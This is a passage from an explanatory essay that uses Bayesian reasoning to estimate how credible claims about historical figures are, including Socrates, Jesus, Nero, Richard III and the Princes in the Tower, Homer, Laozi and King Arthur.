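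Their accounts are much weaker evidence about his generosity. The chaplain lived on the king's money, so he might praise a generous king with probability 0.95 and a stingy one with probability 0.8. The exile had lost his land, so he might call a generous king grasping with probability 0.7 and a stingy one with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratios for generosity are about 1.19 and 0.78, which nearly cancel, so a prior of 0.5 becomes 0.48. A second exile writing independently would raise the ratio for the king's existence to 125,000, but would lower the credence in his generosity only to 0.42. If the second exile had copied the first, his account would not change the ratio for existence or the credence in generosity.

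Both men could also be telling the truth. The same king could have founded a hospital and ruined three towns with taxes, and each man could be describing different acts. A trait summarizes many acts over many years, and a historian usually has reports of only a few of those acts.

Portraits of a person combine several traits, so they are less certain still. Suppose a biographer has a credence of 0.99 that someone existed and, assuming that they did, a credence of 0.8 in each of five independent traits. The credence in the full portrait is

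0.99 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.32

Although each trait is probably right, at least one of the five is probably wrong. The chance that at least four are right is about 0.73, so the biographer may well have a good likeness without knowing which trait is wrong. If the traits were either all right or all wrong, like the 500 claims from one chronicle, the credence in the full portrait would be 0.79.

### How little it takes to have existed

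A minimal existence claim, as in Carrier's calculation about Jesus, is the weakest statement that, if true, would mean a named person existed. It isn't obvious how weak that statement can be. Ludwig Wittgenstein noted that "Moses did not exist" could mean that the Israelites had no single leader when they left Egypt, that their leader had another name, or that nobody did everything attributed to Moses in the Bible.

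Some philosophers concluded that a name refers to whoever fits enough of the descriptions people attach to it. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke compares this theory to a vote in which some descriptions count more than others. Under the theory, a name refers to nobody if the vote doesn't pick anyone out.

Kripke thinks the theory is wrong. Moses might have chosen to spend his days pleasantly at the Egyptian court, and he would still have existed without doing any of the things the Bible says he did. Kripke also has an argument about what scholars might discover, rather than what might have happened. If they found that a story was largely false, it could be a legend about a real person or about nobody.

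Kripke's example is Jonah. According to the scholars he cites, everything in the story is legendary, including the big fish and the preaching in Nineveh, except that Jonah was a Hebrew prophet. They still think he was real, because the Second Book of Kings mentions him separately. Even his name was not "Jonah", since Hebrew has no "J" sound. Kripke allows that someone may say "The Jonah of the book never existed", but compares this to saying that the Hitler of Nazi propaganda never existed.

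On Kripke's view, most people learn a person's name from others, who learned it from others before them, in a chain that leads back to the person. Each speaker must mean the same person as the speaker they learned the name from, so someone who calls a pet aardvark Napoleon is not talking about the emperor. This suggests a minimal existence claim for people in old stories: a real person is at the start of the chain, and those who passed the stories on meant them to be about that person.

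The choice of definition can change the credence greatly. Suppose a scholar has a credence of 0.6 that the stories about Moses began with a real man. If they did, each of five main stories has an independent probability of 0.2 of being true.

| What "Moses existed" requires | Credence |
|---|---|
| A real man at the start of the chain | 0.6 |
| The same, with at least one story true | 0.40 |
| The same, with at least three stories true | 0.03 |
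| The same, with all five stories true | 0.0002 |

Two scholars could therefore agree about all the evidence, yet one could tell the public that Moses probably existed and the other that he almost certainly did not. Each should specify which claim they mean.

Even the weakest definition needs the condition about what people meant. Arthur Conan Doyle modelled Sherlock Holmes partly on Joseph Bell, an Edinburgh surgeon, but Holmes did not exist, because Doyle was not telling stories about Bell. It can be very hard to know whether an ancient author was doing what Doyle did. We also learn very little from the weakest claim. If we know only that there was a real man behind Moses, we still don't know whether he ever saw Egypt.

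### Socrates

Socrates wrote nothing that survives. The comic playwright Aristophanes portrayed him in *Clouds* in 423 BCE, when Socrates was in his forties. In the play, Socrates hangs in a basket to study the sky and runs a school where students pay to learn to make the weaker argument win. Plato and Xenophon, who both knew him, wrote about him after an Athenian jury condemned him to death in 399 BCE for impiety and corrupting the young. Aristotle was born fifteen years after the execution and studied with Plato.

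Socrates's existence is about as secure as that of any private citizen of the period. Aristophanes needed a target his audience would recognise, and other comic poets mocked Socrates too, while Plato and Xenophon wanted to defend him. These writers had opposing purposes, but they all needed a real Socrates, so a credence above 0.999 seems right for his existence, and 0.999 for his trial and execution.

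Socrates' ugliness is also fairly secure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the surviving sources agree on it, although Athenians tended to associate beauty with goodness. His admirers therefore had a reason not to mention it. Plato does contrast the ugly face with the fine mind, and a writer could have exaggerated the ugliness for that purpose, so the credence is 0.95 rather than higher.

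The sources disagree most about what Socrates thought. Plato's Socrates claims to know very little and questions people until they contradict themselves, but in some dialogues he explains a theory of Forms, the perfect and unchanging patterns of things such as beauty and justice. Xenophon's Socrates gives sensible advice on generalship, farming and quarrels between brothers. Aristotle reports that Socrates looked for general definitions but, unlike Plato, did not treat them as existing separately from particular things.

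Aristotle never met Socrates, but he spent about twenty years in Plato's school and could have asked people who had known him. Suppose the probability that Aristotle would deny Socrates held the theory of Forms is 0.05 if Socrates did hold it and 0.6 if he did not. Suppose also that the probability that Plato would attribute the theory to Socrates in his dialogues is 0.9 if it was Socrates's and 0.5 if it was Plato's own. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 0.15, which lowers a prior of 0.5 to 0.13.

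The 0.5 for Plato is high because friends of Socrates wrote so many imaginary conversations with him that Aristotle treated them as a kind of literature. Xenophon says he attended a dinner party that he sets in 422 BCE, when he was probably a small boy. A historian cannot average the portraits either, because a man halfway between Plato's philosopher and Xenophon's adviser might resemble neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates* warns that finding the historical Socrates may be impossible.

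It is also uncertain whether Socrates charged for teaching. Aristophanes shows him charging, while Plato and Xenophon deny that he did. They were his friends, and paid teachers had a poor reputation, so they would have denied it either way. But Plato's Socrates points to his poverty in front of a jury of his neighbours, many of whom would have known whether he was poor. A credence of about 0.15 that he charged fees seems fair.

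### Jesus

Most scholars think that Jesus existed, for reasons given earlier, and the credences here assume that he did. A reader who prefers Carrier's 0.32 probability that Jesus existed would multiply each credence by that number.

The crucifixion under Pontius Pilate is the most secure event of Jesus's life. All four Gospels describe it, adding to the evidence from Paul and Tacitus mentioned earlier. Crucifixion was a degrading punishment for rebels and slaves and was awkward to explain to converts, so early Christians probably didn't invent it. A credence of 0.98 seems reasonable.

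Nearly as many scholars accept that John the Baptist baptised Jesus. John offered baptism for the forgiveness of sins, which made it an odd thing for Jesus to need. Mark tells the story plainly, but in Matthew, John protests that Jesus should be baptising him instead. Luke mentions the baptism only briefly, and the Gospel of John includes the Baptist but omits the baptism. Matthew and Luke had read Mark, so their accounts add little evidence that the event happened, but their changes are evidence that Christians found the story uncomfortable.

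Mark, the earliest Gospel, shows no discomfort about John baptizing Jesus, unlike the later Gospels. A Christian might also have invented the scene so that a famous prophet could introduce Jesus. Suppose the chance of finding this pattern in the Gospels is 0.5 if the baptism happened and 0.05 if it did not. John drew large crowds, so a prior of 0.5 is reasonable, which gives a posterior of 0.91.

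Jesus's teachings are much harder to establish than his existence. Albert Schweitzer argued in 1906 that Jesus expected God to end the present order very soon. In the 1980s and 1990s, a group of American scholars called the Jesus Seminar instead concluded that he was a teacher of wisdom who spoke in short sayings and parables. They voted on each saying with coloured beads and accepted as authentic about 18 per cent of the words the Gospels attribute to him.

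Schweitzer's view that Jesus expected the end soon has one strong argument in its favour. John the Baptist preached a coming judgement before Jesus began preaching, and Paul expected the end within his own lifetime. If Jesus did not expect it, he disagreed with both the teacher he followed and the followers he left. But those followers could have gone back to John's ideas after the crucifixion, when they came to believe that Jesus had risen, so a credence of 0.7 is high enough.

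The claim that Jesus thought he was the Messiah deserves a credence of about 0.5. The Gospels report that the Romans put "King of the Jews" on the cross, which suggests that somebody had called him the Messiah or king, perhaps only his accusers. In Mark, when Peter calls him the Messiah, Jesus orders the disciples to tell nobody. In John, he speaks openly of his unity with God. Writers who worshipped him had reason to make his claims clearer and grander over time. The secrecy in Mark could be a memory, or a way to explain why so few people had heard such claims while he was alive.

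We can't use this kind of calculation to judge Jesus's kindness, temper or humour, because hardly any evidence about them comes from outside the movement he founded. Even an accurate collection of his sayings might not help much, because followers remember what they can use, and a congregation in Corinth would have had little use for a joke he told over supper.

### Nero

The character of Nero, who ruled from 54 to 68 CE, is hard to judge because most of the surviving writers disliked him. Tacitus and Cassius Dio were senators, and Nero had humiliated and killed senators. Suetonius was an imperial secretary who liked to report scandal. Tacitus and Suetonius wrote about fifty years after Nero's death, and Dio about a century after them. All three drew on earlier histories that are now lost, so their agreement is often weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses.

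Josephus, who visited Rome under Nero, wrote that some historians had favoured Nero out of gratitude, while others hated him so much that they told shameless lies. The favourable histories are lost, but a later dynasty had little reason to recopy them, so the survival of only hostile ones is weak evidence that Nero was a tyrant. If the probability that only hostile histories survive is 0.95 for a tyrant and 0.7 for an average emperor whom rebels had overthrown, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4.

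Coins, inscriptions and administrative papyri make Nero's existence and reign certain for any practical purpose. The claim that he had his mother, Agrippina, killed in AD 59 deserves a credence of about 0.95. Tacitus, Suetonius and Cassius Dio all report it, and Nero himself told the Senate that she had died after plotting against him, so even the official version treated her death as political. The three historians agree less on the details, such as the plan to kill her with a boat built to collapse.

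The evidence that Nero burned Rome in 64 is weak. Suetonius and Dio state it as fact, but Tacitus reports that earlier writers disagreed about whether the fire was an accident. He adds that Nero was away at Antium when it started, and that he came back and opened his gardens to the homeless. The fire also destroyed part of Nero's palace. He built a huge new one on the cleared land, which would have started rumours whether or not he was guilty. If the prior for an emperor burning his own capital is 0.01, and such rumours had a probability of 0.9 if he did it and 0.4 if he did not, the posterior is about 0.02.

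Nero may have killed his pregnant wife Poppaea with a kick, as Tacitus, Suetonius and Cassius Dio all report. But Greek writers told very similar stories about earlier tyrants, including the Persian king Cambyses. Ancient authors reused stories of such crimes, much as they reused memorable remarks and attributed them to different generals. Since Poppaea could easily have died from complications of pregnancy, a credence of 0.25 seems enough.

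The British Museum's 2021 exhibition on Nero presented his reputation as owing much to his enemies. Some of the best evidence for this is that at least three men claimed to be Nero in the twenty years after his death and attracted followers in the eastern provinces. They would have had no reason to impersonate an emperor everybody hated, so Nero must have been popular with some people, though he could still have been murderous at court.

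### Richard III and his nephews

The argument about Richard III also centres on supposed impostors who may have been real princes. When Edward IV of England died in April 1483, his sons Edward V and Richard, Duke of York, were twelve and nine. Their uncle Richard lodged them in the Tower of London, had them declared illegitimate and took the throne. Nobody saw them in public again. Richard died fighting Henry VII's army at Bosworth in 1485, so he could not be questioned about the boys. Henry's first parliament accused Richard of shedding infants' blood.

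Even people who doubt that the skeleton found in Leicester is Richard III's accept that he existed. According to The Independent, most historians believe that he killed the Princes in the Tower, despite a lack of hard evidence.

The most detailed early account is by Sir Thomas More, who wrote about thirty years later. In his *History of King Richard III*, Richard's servant Sir James Tyrell arranges the murder, and Miles Forest and John Dighton smother the boys in bed. Richard's defenders have long dismissed the account as propaganda for the Tudors, Henry VII's dynasty, and More certainly got some names and ages wrong.

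In *Richard III, the Princes in the Tower, and Thomas More* (2021), the historian Tim Thornton identified two of Henry VIII's prominent servants, Edward and Miles Forest, as sons of the alleged murderer. More knew them both. Dighton was apparently alive and living in Calais, where More spent months while working on his history. In an interview about his later article, *Sir William Capell and a Royal Chain*, Thornton describes a letter from More's 1515 embassy to Bruges, with More's signature at the foot and the younger Miles Forest named at the head as messenger. He also points out that More's history circulated in only a few handwritten copies, which is a poor way to spread propaganda.

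Thornton later discovered a 1516 will in which Margaret Capell, the widow of a Lord Mayor of London, left her son a chain that had belonged to "young King Edward the V". Her sister was Tyrell's wife, and her husband's lawyer was More's father. The chain is the first known trace of the boys' possessions. Thornton thinks it may have reached the Capells through the murder, but allows that it may instead have come to them when the king's property was distributed.

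The Richard III Society's *Society Statement on upcoming Princes programme* suggests other ways the chain could have reached Margaret. Sir William Capell was a moneylender who took metalwork as security, and another of Margaret's brothers-in-law, Giles Daubeney, had served in Edward IV's household. Nothing shows that Tyrell ever had the chain. Chris Skidmore, a biographer of Richard, says in Counter's *Did Richard III really kill his nephews?* (2025) that the gentry were a tight-knit community who all married each other, so a family link to Tyrell may mean little. A curator quoted in The National Archives' *Extraordinary new clue about the Princes in the Tower* concluded that the will "raises more questions than it answers".

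#### The case for survival

Philippa Langley, who led the search for Richard's grave, thinks both boys survived. Her case is in The Missing Princes Project's *How History's Greatest Cold Case Was Solved*, the 2025 edition of a book based on ten years of research by more than 300 volunteers. The project identifies the boys with the two pretenders who tried to overthrow Henry VII, known to most historians as Lambert Simnel and Perkin Warbeck.

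The project's main document for Edward V is a receipt of December 1487, from an archive in Lille, for 400 pikes for the nephew of Margaret of Burgundy, "son of King Edward, late her brother". *The 'cold case' of the Princes in the Tower* (Beer, 2026), an account of a lecture Langley gave in Durham, gives the number as 100, which shows how quickly a number can change in retelling. For the younger brother, the project has a first-person story of his escape in a manuscript from Gelderland, a pledge of 30,000 florins under the seal of "Richard of England", and a letter in which Maximilian, the ruler allied with Margaret, mentions three natural marks on the young man's body.

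The project had experts confirm that the documents are genuine, and it argues that the clerks who wrote such records had no reason to lie. But an honest clerk could still record a false claim from his employer. The historian Michael Hicks, in *Historic doubts about the survival of the Princes in the Tower*, answers that an impostor would have needed the manuscript and the pledge just as much as a real prince. Their likelihood ratio is therefore about 1. The marks don't distinguish a prince from an impostor either, because no known description of the prince as a child mentions them. By contrast, a record of Richard's uneven shoulders existed centuries before anyone found the Leicester skeleton.

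The Lille receipt is slightly stronger evidence. Henry's government maintained that the boy crowned in Dublin in 1487 was posing as the Earl of Warwick, who was also Margaret's nephew but was the son of Edward IV's brother. The receipt suggests that his backers presented him as a son of Edward IV himself. This is more probable if he really was one, perhaps 0.8 against 0.4 if he was not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

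Langley also argues that royal families would never have insulted their own blood by crowning a commoner. Beer finds this too trusting, since Margaret and Maximilian both wanted Henry VII off the throne and had much to gain from a friendly king of England. Warbeck's confession after his capture that he came from Tournai is no better evidence, because a prisoner of Henry's would probably have signed it whether or not it was true.

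#### Putting numbers on the princes

Three English kings, Edward II, Richard II and Henry VI, had lost their thrones to rivals in the previous two centuries, and all three died in captivity. The formula 1 / (n + 2), used earlier for Palonen's black balls, gives a prior of 0.2 that the next such prisoner would survive. Richard III also never showed the boys in public, even when rumours of their deaths were helping to stir up rebellion. He could not have shown them if they were dead, and there was perhaps a one in three chance that he would keep them hidden if they were alive. When an impostor claimed to be the Earl of Warwick in 1487, Henry VII had the real earl paraded through London.

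The prior odds that at least one boy outlived Richard are 1 to 4. The silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and the Lille receipt has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the posterior odds are 1 to 6, a credence of 0.14. If both boys died before Richard, the probability that he ordered their deaths is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for other explanations, such as illness or an ally acting alone.

Suppose that, before Thornton's work, we gave More's version a probability of one fifth, given that Richard was guilty. The real names might have a likelihood ratio of only 2, because a writer repeating a false rumour would probably have used real names too. The chain might have a ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio of 3 is if anything too high, because More could have heard the rumour about Tyrell from the Capells.

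| What happened to the princes | Before Thornton's findings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Richard had them killed much as More describes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Richard had them killed in some other way | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| They died before Bosworth without his order | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| At least one outlived him | 0.14 | 0.11 |

More's version becomes more than twice as probable, but the probability that Richard was guilty rises only from 0.77 to 0.83, because most of what More's version gains comes from other versions in which he was also guilty. Thornton says that historians work on the balance of probabilities and seldom reach proof beyond reasonable doubt. On these figures, the case against Richard would meet the first standard but not the second.

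The choice of reference class also matters here. Langley's supporters could point out that rulers sometimes spared children. Henry IV kept the two Mortimer boys, who had a strong claim to his throne, in custody without killing them, and Richard left the young Warwick alive. With a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the credence in survival before Thornton's findings would be 0.40. Bayes's theorem requires both sides to estimate how probable the same evidence would be if they were wrong, so it doesn't support Langley's claim to CBS News that "the onus is now on them to find the evidence that the boys died".

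DNA testing could settle part of the question. In 1674 workmen at the Tower found the bones of two children, which are now in an urn in Westminster Abbey. Langley thinks the bones are far too old to be the princes' and wants them tested, while Hicks opposes disturbing them. Only the monarch can give permission, and the Richard III Society's *FAQs* describes reports that King Charles would look favourably on a request as inaccurate. If DNA showed that the children were the princes, and their ages at death matched the princes' ages in 1483, the survival theory would be ruled out. But the credence that Richard ordered their deaths would rise only from 0.83 to about 0.93, because bones cannot show who gave an order. If the DNA did not match, little would change, because the princes' bodies could be somewhere else.

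Even if Richard had the princes murdered, that would not settle his character either. *Richard III*, a series in which Skidmore discusses the reign with Mizen (2026), describes a king whom many saw as benevolent but who faced rumours about the princes until his death. His only parliament made it easier for accused people to get bail. The claim that he took some interest in fair justice might deserve a credence of 0.8, and it is compatible with his having had two children killed.

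### Homer, Laozi and King Arthur

It is still uncertain whether some famous people existed. We have no account from anyone who knew them, and the earliest surviving stories date from generations after they supposedly lived. The credences below are again illustrative.

| Person | Weaker claim | Credence | Stronger claim | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homer | One poet gave the *Iliad* roughly its present form | 0.7 | The same poet composed the *Odyssey* | 0.3 |
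| Laozi | A real teacher stands at the start of the stories | 0.4 | He wrote most of the *Daodejing* | 0.1 |
| Arthur | A real war leader stands at the start of the stories | 0.35 | He won the battle of Badon | 0.1 |

The *Iliad* exists, so somebody composed it, but it is uncertain whether one person composed most of it. In the 1930s Milman Parry showed that its stock phrases come from a long tradition of oral performance, to which many singers must have contributed, though a single poet could still have shaped the whole poem. Greek cities competed to be Homer's birthplace, and the surviving biographies of him are late and full of invention.

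The classicist Martin West argued that a guild of performers invented both Homer and his name. If he was right, a brilliant poet may have composed the *Iliad*, but the chain of people talking about "Homer" does not lead back to that poet. Someone who defines Homer as whoever composed the *Iliad* can therefore have a higher credence in his existence than someone who follows Kripke's chain. This is the opposite of the result for Moses, where the definition by deeds gave a much lower credence.

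Laozi means "Old Master", which could be a title for more than one person. Around 100 BCE, the historian Sima Qian described him as an archivist who met Confucius, but also mentioned other candidates and admitted that nobody knew which was right. The oldest known copies of parts of the *Daodejing*, on bamboo strips from about 300 BCE, do not identify an author. We have no early source that mentions him for reasons unrelated to the book or the fame of its teaching.

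Arthur is supposed to have fought the Saxons in Britain around the year 500. Gildas, who wrote within living memory of the battle of Badon, doesn't mention him. This is only moderate evidence against Arthur's existence, because Gildas was writing a sermon on the sins of the Britons and named few people. The earliest securely dated account of Arthur's battles is from about 830, and in it he kills 960 men at Badon single-handed. Camelot and the Round Table first appear more than three centuries later.

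A single inscription can make a person's existence much more probable, as happened with King David. Some scholars had doubted that he existed, since the Bible was practically the only source. In 1993 archaeologists at Tel Dan in northern Israel found part of a stone on which an enemy king boasted of his victories in the ninth century BCE. Most specialists read one phrase on it as "House of David", the dynasty that ruled Judah. An enemy had no reason to invent a founder for the family he was fighting, so the phrase is strong evidence that David existed, though not that he killed Goliath.
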